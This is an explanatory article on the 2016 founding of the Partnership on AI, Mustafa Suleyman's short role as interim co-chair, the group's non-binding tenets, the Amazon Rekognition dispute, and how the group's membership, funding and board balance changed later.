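# Mustafa Suleyman and the founding of the Partnership on AI

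## How was the Partnership on AI founded, and what was Suleyman's part?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit through which companies, charities, universities and media organisations try to agree on good practice in artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016 under its full name, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Its interim co-chairs at the launch were Eric Horvitz, who ran a Microsoft research laboratory, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. Profiles of Suleyman still mention the role, but nearly all the public evidence of it comes from the launch and the next few months.

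In 2016 Suleyman was DeepMind's head of applied AI, looking for practical uses for the company's research. That February he had launched DeepMind Health, which built software with clinicians in Britain's National Health Service. His biography on PAI's first website, which survives as Partnership on AI's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists a telephone counselling service that he helped to set up after leaving Oxford at 19, a job as a policy officer for the Mayor of London, and Reos Partners, a consultancy that he helped to start, but no research career. Reos ran large workshops in which governments, companies and charities worked on a shared problem. Suleyman therefore had years of experience bringing together groups with competing interests before PAI was founded.

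DeepMind's position inside Google was a little awkward. Google had paid $650 million for the company, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*, and Suleyman's job included putting DeepMind's technology into Google's products. But Google also had another AI group, Google Brain, which Greg Corrado had co-founded. As part of the 2014 deal, Google had promised an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. Two and a half years later, The Guardian's *'Partnership on AI' formed by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft* (2016) noted that nobody outside could tell whether the board had ever met.

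When PAI was founded, Horvitz was an established scientist who had worried about AI's social effects for some time. He was a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and around 2009 he had organised a study in which researchers assessed how likely "super-intelligence" was. He also funded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that plans to report on AI's effects on society every five years.

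### From informal talks to the launch

Researchers at the five companies had been discussing the effects of their work for "many years" before they had an organisation, according to Guruduth Banavar, an IBM vice president, in an NPR report available through WRVO as *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On their website, the founders described conversations at workshops, conferences and smaller meetings. They dated the idea of a joint nonprofit to early 2016, when several research scientists began to discuss it informally. Together, the accounts suggest years of conversation followed by some months of organising. Neither Banavar nor the founders named the person who first proposed the nonprofit, so there is no good reason to credit Suleyman or Horvitz with the idea.

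The talks became public on 1 September 2016, when The New York Times published John Markoff's *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. Markoff relied on four people who were helping to create the group and had no permission to speak about it. The founders wanted a "self-policing" organisation but had not settled its name or what it would do. A memorandum circulating among the companies set out a tentative plan to announce it in mid-September. Their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and non-governmental organisations work together on free expression and privacy. A board that mixed companies and charities suited Suleyman's background, but it may not reflect his influence, because the organisers already had a working example to copy.

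Markoff reported that DeepMind had asked to take part separately from Google and that the negotiators had not resolved the question. By the launch they had reached something like a compromise, and the companies presented "DeepMind/Google" as one founding member with one seat. The Guardian at first described Google's involvement as "explicitly through" DeepMind, then changed the wording within hours to say that DeepMind led it. Suleyman and Corrado issued a joint statement, and *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) included both men among PAI's leaders.

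Two days after Markoff's report, mathbabe's blog post *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016) objected that unnamed insiders at very powerful companies were deciding what counted as benefit and harm, with no way for outsiders to see how.

The founding companies formally announced the partnership on 28 September at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Suleyman represented DeepMind and Google, and Horvitz represented Microsoft. Facebook sent Yann LeCun, its director of AI research, and IBM sent Francesca Rossi, a research scientist who also worked on AI ethics. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, represented Amazon but is missing from the launch photograph in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016). Apple was still in talks about joining.

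### The design the companies announced

The founders planned to give corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board, according to their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that the board would have ten seats, with one for each founding company and the rest for people from universities and nonprofits. An executive director would run the organisation day to day. At launch, neither the director nor the non-corporate board members had been appointed.

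The companies pledged several years of funding but did not disclose the amount, Benjamin Romano reported in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). Horvitz told Romano that PAI would nonetheless be "fiercely independent", and pointed to its balanced board as the safeguard. That board had been promised but was not yet in place, and the existing board would choose the first outsiders.

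PAI's members were to carry out research and publish it under an open licence, so that anyone could read and reuse it. Subjects included fairness, privacy, transparency, the reliability of AI systems and how people work with them. The founders also planned to set up working groups for sectors such as healthcare and transport, and to fund studies by third parties. They said they would make much of PAI's discussion public, along with its results and guidance.

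They also stated that PAI did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", but each company kept its own lobbyists, as Romano pointed out. The founders gave PAI no power over its members' products. Banavar acknowledged the group could not stop rogue uses of AI, and the NPR report described its purpose as in effect advisory.

Along with the plan, the founders published eight tenets that members would try to uphold. Horvitz gave one of the few accounts of how the companies dealt with one another during the drafting, in the Xconomy interview the week of the launch. He said he felt free to make decisions for Microsoft, but as drafts went back and forth, he got the sense that lawyers at some of the other companies were checking what the words might mean for business. He did not think anyone felt at the end that the wording was a compromise.

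### Why the companies did it

Horvitz gave two main reasons, the first of which was public anxiety. Statt reports in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* that Horvitz said recent hyperbole about the threat from AI had become an "echo chamber of anxiety", which had helped to push him and his colleagues into forming the nonprofit. Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford, had analysed 30 years of New York Times articles about AI. They found that discussion had risen sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worries about loss of control over AI, its ethics and its effect on work had grown in recent years. Coverage in that newspaper, at least, was therefore not an echo chamber of anxiety overall, so Horvitz's complaint makes more sense as one about those specific fears.

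His other reason was that research on the social effects of AI had fallen behind the technology, partly because a company with a slightly better algorithm won far more attention, which drove everyone to work faster on capability. Horvitz gave Xconomy examples. Developers might train a system on data with hidden biases and not realise it until someone pointed to a bad decision. A doctor might want to know why a system had marked a patient as likely to be readmitted to hospital, and the system's builders might be unable to explain it well. PAI could look for the best methods of finding bias in data, or pay outside researchers to do so. It could also work on standards where people couldn't agree on the underlying ethics. For example, people might never agree on what a self-driving car should do in every emergency, but they could still require the car's built-in trade-offs to be clear to its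 users, and perhaps open to change.

Journalists mostly saw avoiding regulation as a further motive. Markoff wrote that people in the industry worried that regulators would jump in to make rules for their AI work, and he presented the self-policing plan as their response. *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, took Markoff to be inferring that the companies wanted to head off government at least as much as to protect the public. Statt described regulation that might slow AI development as "looming" over the launch. Parloff instead emphasized calming public fears about robots and lost jobs.

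The evidence that the founders wanted to pre-empt regulation is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because the MIT Sloan piece draws on Markoff, and Markoff did not attribute the point about regulators to any of his four sources. The participants' public statements were milder. Horvitz said PAI was open to working with government bodies, and thought its research might show regulators where rules for AI would be appropriate. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, said he respected government's role but that policy often lagged behind technology. Still, a company can want both to learn about bias in its systems and to write the standards before a legislature does, and the "self-policing" language of early September suggests that the founders had both in mind.

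### What the co-chairing amounted to

PAI's first website listed Suleyman and Horvitz each as "Interim Co-Chair". The founders had not finished appointing the board, so the two men were in effect chairing a group of five company representatives, in which Suleyman represented DeepMind/Google.

He did not keep it for long. In January 2017 PAI named its first full board in a statement reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group*. Apple had joined, and the founders had added six independent members to match the six companies, bringing the board to twelve. Corrado held the Google/DeepMind seat. Suleyman, one of the two people who had fronted the launch four months earlier, was not on the list, and PAI did not explain the change. The board held its first meeting on 3 February in San Francisco.

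It is unclear whether Suleyman was still co-chair at that point. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) describes Horvitz as "interim co-chair" in the same week that PAI announced the board. That title implies there was another co-chair, and Suleyman is the only person known to have shared it with Horvitz.

The best evidence of the two men acting together is *Partnership on AI* (Horvitz and Suleyman, 2017), a welcome letter to organisations thinking of joining, which was online by April 2017. They signed it as "Founding Co-Chairs". They wrote that advances in AI raised concerns about safety, fairness and transparency, and that AI would probably create great wealth, but it was uncertain how widely people would share in it. They hoped that PAI would put more effort into using AI for health, education, transport and science. They let the partners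 decide PAI's activities, but said they had wanted from the outset "a place for open critique and reflection". The new title does not establish how long Suleyman served, since he could have kept it after giving up the work.

From then on, Horvitz appears without Suleyman in PAI's records. He signed *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz) as board chair in December 2020, when PAI's first executive director resigned. A board list from about 2021 on the Partnership on AI website has Corrado for Google and the researcher Thore Graepel for DeepMind, which by then had the separate seat it seems to have wanted in 2016. Suleyman had moved to Google full-time in 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mustafa Suleyman*. When Horvitz's term ended in October 2023, the Partnership on AI (2023) called him its "Founding Board Chair" and did not mention Suleyman.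 The Partnership on AI (2024) used the same title for Horvitz when it announced a gift from Microsoft in his honour.

The titles "founding co-chair" and "founding board chair" may both be accurate. The simplest explanation is that Suleyman and Horvitz jointly led the interim group of companies, and Horvitz then became the first chair of the full board. The Partnership on AI's later *About Us* page still linked to the letter from "our Founding Co-Chairs".

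There appears to be no public record of when Suleyman's role ended. It must have ended before December 2020, and his absence from the January 2017 board suggests an early date. The role was already over when AI Magazine (2024) printed a profile saying that he "co-chairs" PAI, and Jerremy Holland of Apple had been chair since the previous October.

There is just as little evidence of what Suleyman did as co-chair. He represented DeepMind and Google at the launch, answered reporters' questions on a conference call, wrote DeepMind's announcement and put his name to the statement with Corrado and the letter with Horvitz. He told The Guardian that PAI was inviting many other research groups to join and that it would meet "frequently". No public minutes or recollections seem to show him chairing a meeting, commissioning research or changing the tenets. He may well have done some of this work, since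 the companies negotiated in private for months and DeepMind's terms were among the last things they settled. Horvitz described his side of those negotiations to a reporter, but there is no comparable account from Suleyman.

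## What did the eight tenets ask of members?

The tenets committed PAI's members to broad aims and left each member to decide how to meet them. A short preamble named climate change, food, inequality, health and education as problems that AI could help with. In plain words, the members in Partnership on AI's *Tenets* undertook to:

1. Seek to make AI benefit and "empower as many people as possible".
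2. Educate and listen to the public, ask for feedback on PAI's focus, and answer questions.
3. Support open research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI.
4. Affirm that AI research and development should involve a broad range of stakeholders and be "accountable" to them.
5. Include people from business, so that PAI understands the concerns and opportunities in particular fields.
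6. Work to maximise the benefits of AI and address its challenges, by:
   - (a) working to protect people's privacy and security;
   - (b) striving to understand and respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect;
   - (c) working to keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible and alert to their technology's effects;
   - (d) ensuring that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy, and "operates within secure constraints";
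   - (e) opposing AI that "would violate international conventions or human rights", and supporting safeguards, as well as technologies that "do no harm".
7. Affirm that people should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate.
8. Strive for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

The wording of the tenets has hardly changed. Romano, writing for Xconomy in launch week, quoted the human-rights clause, 6(e), exactly as it appears in later copies. *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018), given to Congress by PAI's executive director, contains the same full list that was published with Horvitz and Suleyman's welcome letter in 2017, apart from the spelling of "dialogue". The line introducing the list does vary. In the 2017 copy the Partnership "shares" the tenets, in Lyons's copy its members share them, and on PAI's own page members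 "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them. None of these versions makes keeping the tenets a condition of membership.

### Promises to talk and promises about conduct

Tenets 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 are mostly about discussion. A member could keep them by publishing research, answering questions, coming to meetings and being open with scientists at other companies. One tenet is devoted to business but none to charities, although the founders had promised non-corporate members half the seats on the board.

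In DeepMind's launch announcement, Suleyman called it critical to "build new models of open collaboration and accountability" around AI. The tenets contain plenty about collaboration but only one statement of belief about accountability. In it, members did not say who could demand an answer from a company or what would happen if it refused.

Tenets 1, 6 and 7 concern what members build and how it affects people. Members will "seek" to spread the benefits of AI, are "working to" protect privacy and are "striving" to respect people's interests, so a company could keep these promises by trying, even if it failed. The promise about understandable systems is weaker still, since members only called this important, and only "for purposes of explaining the technology". A bank that refused someone a loan on the advice of a system nobody could interpret would not have broken it.

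Two verbs in the sixth tenet are firmer. "Ensuring" that AI is reliable is on its face a promise of a result, though members set no level of reliability for a product to reach. "Opposing" AI that would violate human rights ties members to an outside standard, because human rights law exists outside PAI and companies can't rewrite it. The clause covers the use of AI as well as its development, so it arguably extends to what customers do with a product. But a company can oppose something in public without promising never to build or sell it. Romano thought some of the tenets borrowed from the Hippocratic Oath, but "do no harm" here describes the technologies that members would promote and doesn't commit the members themselves to doing no harm. Horvitz suspected that company lawyers had checked the drafts, and if they did, they would have found little to worry them.

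### What an enforceable code would have added

The tenets set no measurable standards, give no one the right to check compliance, and carry no penalties, so they cannot be enforced. Under an enforceable privacy rule, for example, a company might have to delete face images within 30 days and let an auditor inspect its servers, and it would lose its membership if the images were still there.

PAI's board approves every application to join, and each company then makes an annual contribution. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes these steps but no procedure for inspecting or expelling a partner. The bylaws may contain a rule on expulsion, but PAI did not mention one in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, which announced changes to the board's size and balance. Other voluntary bodies do publish such rules. For example, Crossref, a nonprofit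 whose members register identifiers for scholarly publications, can end a membership for unpaid fees, for breaking its rules or for conduct that harms the organisation.

PAI was fairly typical of AI ethics, though. AlgorithmWatch's *In the realm of paper tigers* covered more than 160 sets of guidelines, only ten of which had practical means of enforcement. Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher in Tübingen, examined 22 of the major guidelines and concluded that they mostly had no effect on AI developers' decisions.

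### The dispute over Rekognition

Within two years, two organisations with people on PAI's board were in open conflict over a product that raised human rights questions. Amazon had held a seat from the start, and in April 2018 Lyons told Congress that the board included a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In May the ACLU released emails about Amazon's sales of its face-recognition software, Rekognition, to police. Thirty-five other organisations signed an open letter, and the ACLU launched a petition demanding that Amazon stop selling the software to governments, according to the ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*.

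In *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, the ACLU said it had already taken its concerns to Amazon, which then removed from its website a suggestion that police use Rekognition on body-camera footage. Amazon's policies still allowed police to do so.

Either Amazon or the ACLU could have cited the human-rights clause in its own support. The ACLU warned that a government could now automate "the identification and tracking of anyone". If such tracking violates human rights, Amazon had promised to oppose it, and selling the software is hard to reconcile with that promise. The ACLU was also a PAI partner, so on this reading its campaign was what the clause required.

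Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud business, replied for the company. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon responds to call to stop marketing facial recognition to police*, Wood said that nobody had reported any police abuse of Rekognition, pointed to the company's acceptable use policy, and cited the prevention of human trafficking as one benefit. On this view, the software itself violated nobody's rights, the policy was the kind of safeguard members had agreed to promote, and potential trafficking victims were among the people AI should benefit.

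Wood's point about reported abuse was fairly weak, since people whom the police misidentify may never learn that software was involved. The ACLU later recalled that in its July 2018 test, which was meant to imitate police use, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress. That result counts against Amazon on the promise of reliable technology. But it could not settle what the human-rights clause required, because the founders had named nobody to decide whether a use violates human rights or whether a seller is responsible for what its customers do.

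Google and Amazon, both founding members, had accepted the same clause but made opposite decisions about face surveillance. Google announced in December 2018 that it would not sell a face surveillance product until the industry had dealt with the dangers. Amazon kept selling its product, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, suggested waiting for society's "immune response" to the problems, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*.

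PAI began a series of workshops on face recognition in September 2019, sixteen months after the open letter. The workshops led to *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), a guide aimed mainly at policymakers. PAI explained, for example, that the software scores how alike two faces are, and that people choose the threshold above which a score counts as a possible match. Police looking for a suspect get more names, and more wrong ones, if the threshold is low, and may miss the right person if it is high. A high score does not mean that the system is accurate, or even that it is "confident". These explanations and the guide's list of questions to ask about a system would help a legislator, but PAI put recommendations on the use of face recognition outside the paper's scope.

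In Partnership on AI's press release *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), the digital rights group Access Now asked for "red lines" around areas where nobody should use facial recognition. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International called the technology one of the key human rights threats of the age. Both organisations welcomed PAI's work, and Bacciarelli said the meetings had been critical in developing Amnesty's own analysis.

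In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Lyons later explained why PAI had not said whether anyone should use face recognition. She said PAI took topics case by case and looked for where it could have the most impact. It had promised not to lobby, but it sometimes opposed a technology, such as algorithms that assess defendants' risk before trial. In 2020 it also argued against PATTERN, a risk-assessment tool that the US Bureau of Prisons used in deciding whom to release early during the pandemic. Public authorities used these tools, whereas Amazon and Microsoft, which both had seats on PAI's board, were among the best-known sellers of face recognition. Lyons did not give that as a reason, but it is hard to believe it made no difference.

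In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling face recognition to American police. The timing suggests that the protests influenced these decisions more than PAI's guide, which had come out four months earlier. Amazon cited its PAI membership in its 2022 proxy statement, telling shareholders that it had worked through the partnership with "organizations such as the ACLU" on the opportunities and challenges of AI.

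### Did members follow PAI's later guidance?

The argument for mild principles is that rivals are more likely to join and talk if competitors and campaigners can't use the rules to punish them. In an endorsement on the Partnership on AI website, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called bringing the major players together the best way to ensure that they shared the same values. PAI did at least keep them together. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists both Amazon and the ACLU as partners, more than seven years after the open letter.

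Published principles also give employees, campaigners and academics a way to try to hold a company to its word, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*. But AlgorithmWatch put the burden of proof on the companies, and thought it fair to assume the principles were "mere window-dressing" where a company had set up no governance mechanism.

PAI's best answer is its later guidance, which was much more specific than the tenets. *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's tenth-anniversary timeline, records that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on how companies obtain data enrichment, the human work of labelling and checking data for AI systems. This is the strongest example because a company adopted guidance about its own dealings with workers.

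Meta's use of PAI's publication norms is weaker evidence. Meta cited the norms, which concern how researchers release their work, when it released its large language model OPT-175B in 2022. Its researchers therefore knew of the norms, but they might have released the model the same way without them.

The largest exercise concerned synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. PAI launched a framework for it in 2023 with ten founding supporters. The following year 16 organisations, including Adobe, OpenAI, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC, reported how they had applied the framework. Partnership on AI's *Annual report 24* (2025) called these case studies in-depth, and by the end of 2025 PAI had drawn lessons from 18 supporters' case studies. However, the organisations had chosen to support the framework and were reporting on themselves, so their accounts are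 poor evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

All these examples come from PAI's own account of its success. There is less outside evidence, and it is less favorable. Access Now, which left in 2020, said it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes. Lyons told VentureBeat that companies had made "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved.

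### Checking whether companies keep their word

PAI has since begun to do some checking itself. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who wrote the report, reviewed more than 150 documents, including papers and websites, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They assessed how well providers share information on usage, support research into effects on society, report incidents and policy violations, and share feedback from users. The review built on guidance that PAI issued in 2023.

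The leading companies had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the rest. Other providers had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. PAI's summary describes these other providers' progress on usage information as both "limited" and "moderate". Pratt and Tanjaya found that the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still can't tell how common serious incidents are.

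Pratt and Tanjaya also found that providers had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing, four years after DeepMind took up the guidance on data enrichment. DeepMind may well follow that guidance, but outsiders have little published research they can use to check. Because Pratt and Tanjaya worked from public documents, they could measure companies' disclosures better than their conduct.

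On 6 July 2026 PAI announced a broader plan. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in the announcement (Partnership on AI, 2026). "What it lacks is proof." PAI will run a website, the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations record their actions, progress and results. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess whether those actions have had real-world effects, using methods guided by a working group of PAI partners and outsiders. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, PAI also promised to track the commitments made at international AI summits.

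The hub will not open to the public until spring 2027, so it is too early to tell how much companies will disclose. They will supply the entries themselves, and PAI has announced no penalty for breaking a commitment or leaving one out. PAI calls the annual report independent, but its partners will be among the organisations under review, and corporate money made up 53% of its revenue in 2025. PAI has also organised the hub around its strategic plan instead of the tenets. If two partners disagreed over a product like Rekognition again, they would still have nobody to decide what the human-rights clause requires.

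## How did the membership grow, and who had influence?

PAI launched in September 2016 without Apple, which was still in talks, or OpenAI, a research laboratory with Elon Musk's backing and $1 billion in funding. Suleyman told The Guardian that the founders were "going to be really opening this up as widely as possible". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, welcomed the launch and said he looked forward to nonprofits being included as "first-class members".

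PAI soon kept Suleyman's promise, but it is harder to judge whether it fulfilled Brockman's hope. Nonprofits got half the votes on the board and came to outnumber companies several times over, but companies provided a large part of the funding and could more easily spare staff for the work.

Apple was the first to join, in January 2017. It had worked with the founders since before the launch, according to PAI's statement in MacDailyNews. *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (Vanian, 2017) quotes a statement by Tom Gruber, who led development of Apple's Siri assistant, calling taking an active role "beneficial to Apple, our customers, and the industry." Dario Amodei of OpenAI joined the board the same month, and by May OpenAI itself was one of PAI's nonprofit partners.

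The table gives the main steps in PAI's growth and Suleyman's position at each, as far as anyone can tell from public records.

| Date | Membership | Suleyman's position |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Five founding companies | Interim co-chair |
| January 2017 | Apple joins, and six independent people join the board | Unclear |
| May 2017 | 22 new partners: eight companies and fourteen nonprofits | Used the title "founding co-chair", duties unclear |
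| April 2018 | More than 50 partners | Probably a director, with Horvitz as chair |
| September 2019 | 100 partners in 12 countries | Director, or recently departed |
| 2024 | 126 partners in 16 countries | None |
| March 2026 | 141 names on the partner list | None |

In May 2017, Partnership on AI (PAI) announced 22 partners, including Intel, Sony, UNICEF and Human Rights Watch. Another 21 followed in October, including Amnesty International and the chipmaker Nvidia. The BBC and The New York Times joined a year later (Partnership on AI, 2018), and the total reached 100 with the partners announced in *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (Partnership on AI, 2019). Growth then slowed a lot. The 2024 figure comes from PAI's annual report for that year, and the latest, 141, is a count of the names in PAI's March 2026 report. This count slightly overstates the number of independent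 organisations because it includes Google, its charity Google.org and DeepMind separately.

Membership also changed more than the totals show. Of the eight companies that joined in May 2017, only Intel and Sony are on the 2026 list, compared with eleven of the fourteen nonprofits. Companies owe PAI a contribution every year, which gives them a regular reason to reconsider their membership. The nonprofits that have left include some of the most combative: Human Rights Watch, Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and Access Now. Only Access Now seems to have explained publicly why it left.

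### Equal votes on the board

Six of the twelve directors named in January 2017 were independents: Amodei; Subbarao Kambhampati of the AAAI and Arizona State University; Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley; Carol Rose of the ACLU; Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation; and Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank. PAI said that all twelve would have equal voting rights.

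If the directors decided by simple majority, each side effectively had a veto, because neither the six companies nor the six independents could pass anything without a vote from the other side. The independents could therefore stop PAI from endorsing a position that suited only the companies, but they could not make a company do anything. An evenly split board would have to settle for a cautious position or none.

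The companies also had a firmer hold on their seats than the independents did. When Gruber and Facebook's Yann LeCun left in November 2018, Apple and Facebook each sent a replacement, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*. The independents had joined as individuals. The existing board picked them for their expertise when their organisations were not yet members, Dave Gershgorn reported for Quartz.

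PAI still described its board as evenly split at the end of 2018, but its tax filing for that year, available through ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, names six company directors and three independents: Rose, Sears and Furman. The filings are not fully reliable, since the 2019 one omits Rose, who appears in those for 2018 and 2020. But if the 2018 list is right, the companies outnumbered the independents two to one for some months. Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2019) announced two more independents that May, Angela Glover Blackwell of the research institute PolicyLink and the roboticist Ayanna Howard.

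Suleyman was one of the six company directors. He was not on the January 2017 list, but the tax filings name him as a director for both 2017 and 2018, with Horvitz as chair. The 2017 entry is doubtful because it also lists two people whom PAI appointed only in November 2018. The 2018 entry is more reliable and puts Suleyman back on the board as an ordinary director about two years after the launch. He kept a vote until Thore Graepel took over DeepMind's seat, which PAI announced in February 2020 in *Welcoming New PAI Board Members*.

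### Money, time and the agenda

Baidu's short membership is the best clue to what companies paid. Partnership on AI (2018) introduced the Chinese search company as its first member from China in October 2018. In *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, Knight (2020) reported for Wired that Baidu had left by June 2020. Baidu cited the cost of membership and its own weaker finances, and told PAI that it hoped to return in 2021, but it is not on the 2026 member list.

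PAI would not tell Knight what Baidu had paid. From PAI's projected revenue of $8.1 million and its 23 for-profit members, Knight inferred that each company gave a sum in the low to mid six figures. An even split would be about $350,000 each, which is probably too high because it leaves out foundation funding. If philanthropy had provided 47% of revenue, as it did in 2025, the average company would have paid a little under $200,000.

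Either sum is tiny for a company that had revenue of $15.4 billion in 2019, so cost is a weak explanation for Baidu's exit. The US government was tightening trade restrictions on Chinese AI companies at the time, though not on Baidu. Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Knight that China and AI had become a "hot potato". Politics is a plausible motive, but neither Baidu nor PAI cited it.

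Companies make up fewer than a fifth of the names on the 2026 list but supplied just over half of the previous year's revenue. PAI's finances have also made it risky to offend them. It took in $17.7 million in its first two full years, when it had few staff, and then spent more than it earned every year from 2019 to 2023. Its net assets fell by more than half before it returned to surplus in 2024. No public evidence shows that a company threatened to withhold its contribution, but PAI's managers would have known that losing a few large contributors would strain its budget.

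Some nonprofit members were wealthy too. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a 2025 grant of $750,000 over a little more than three years, and Sears of MacArthur was PAI's first vice-chair. A small campaign group lacked such resources and also had to find staff time for PAI's work.

Most of that work began after October 2017, when PAI hired Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House and then held a fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation. By April 2018 more than 120 people from member organisations had signed up for the first three working groups, which dealt with AI's effects on jobs, with fairness and transparency, and with systems whose failure could endanger people. One company and one nonprofit led each group. Lyons testified to Congress that partners would contribute to PAI's decisions but "never individually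 dictate" them.

Shared leadership kept a company from running a working group alone. But Lyons acknowledged that the work was often voluntary and that civil society organisations found it particularly hard to support. A large company can assign a policy specialist to a working group for a year, while a charity with a handful of staff may have to take someone off a campaign. In May 2017 PAI had announced a fellowship for people at nonprofits, but eleven months later Lyons described a full programme of support for civil society groups as still in its early stages. PAI's public record contains little about how much help these groups eventually got.

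PAI's employees also had influence. By September 2019, PAI had more than twenty staff in San Francisco, according to AI and Faith's *Partnership on AI Announces New Partners at Annual Meeting in London*. VentureBeat reported that staff wrote the policy papers and that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to each paper. Outsiders therefore can't tell who asked for a sentence to be added or removed.

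The founders set the tenets before any nonprofit joined, and the board chose the first projects at a retreat in Chicago before most of the 22 partners of May 2017 had joined. In October 2020 Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had no research or committee on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies. A week earlier, a congressional subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founding members, were monopolies. PAI did have a project on sharing AI's economic gains more widely, which is a more comfortable subject for large companies than their own market power.

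### Two complaints from inside

In *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017), Romano wrote that it would be interesting to watch how much influence the nonprofits had on issues that could conflict with the companies' business. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an essay for The Intercept, that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on their products. He also argued that PAI's recommendations consistently matched what the companies wanted.

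The main example was a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of software to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the software altogether and objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. One colleague wrote that "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI". Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, complained privately to a financier that PAI's members "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame urged Ito to leave PAI, but the Media Lab stayed and is still on the 2026 list.

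The emails are good evidence that some academic partners felt ignored, but not that nonprofits had no power. Rose of the ACLU had a vote on the board, and PAI's staff did change the statement. The final version added that many experts thought a risk score alone could never justify detaining someone without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and said it was easy to make because none of the major companies in PAI sold such software. PAI later opposed using these tools before trial, which was much closer to what the critics had wanted.

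Ochigame was not a neutral witness, having campaigned against prisons and left Ito's research group in August 2019, immediately after Ito apologised for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein. But the essay also raised the problem that companies funded some of the nonprofits, which equal votes could not solve. Microsoft gave Data & Society its initial grant, and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded the AI Now Institute. Both institutes were PAI partners. Neither had to agree with its funders, and AI Now has often criticised them, but a simple count of companies and nonprofits overstates how independent the two sides were of each other.

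In the essay, Ochigame described a meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", and both said that their original intentions had been nobler. In a message before the meeting, Ito recalled Suleyman wanting PAI to be "much more substantive". If Ochigame's account is accurate, Suleyman was privately critical of corporate AI ethics while he was probably still a PAI director. However, the essay quotes Ito's message rather than Suleyman himself, so it is unclear how much of his criticism was aimed at PAI itself. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and PAI does not seem to have published a reply to the essay.

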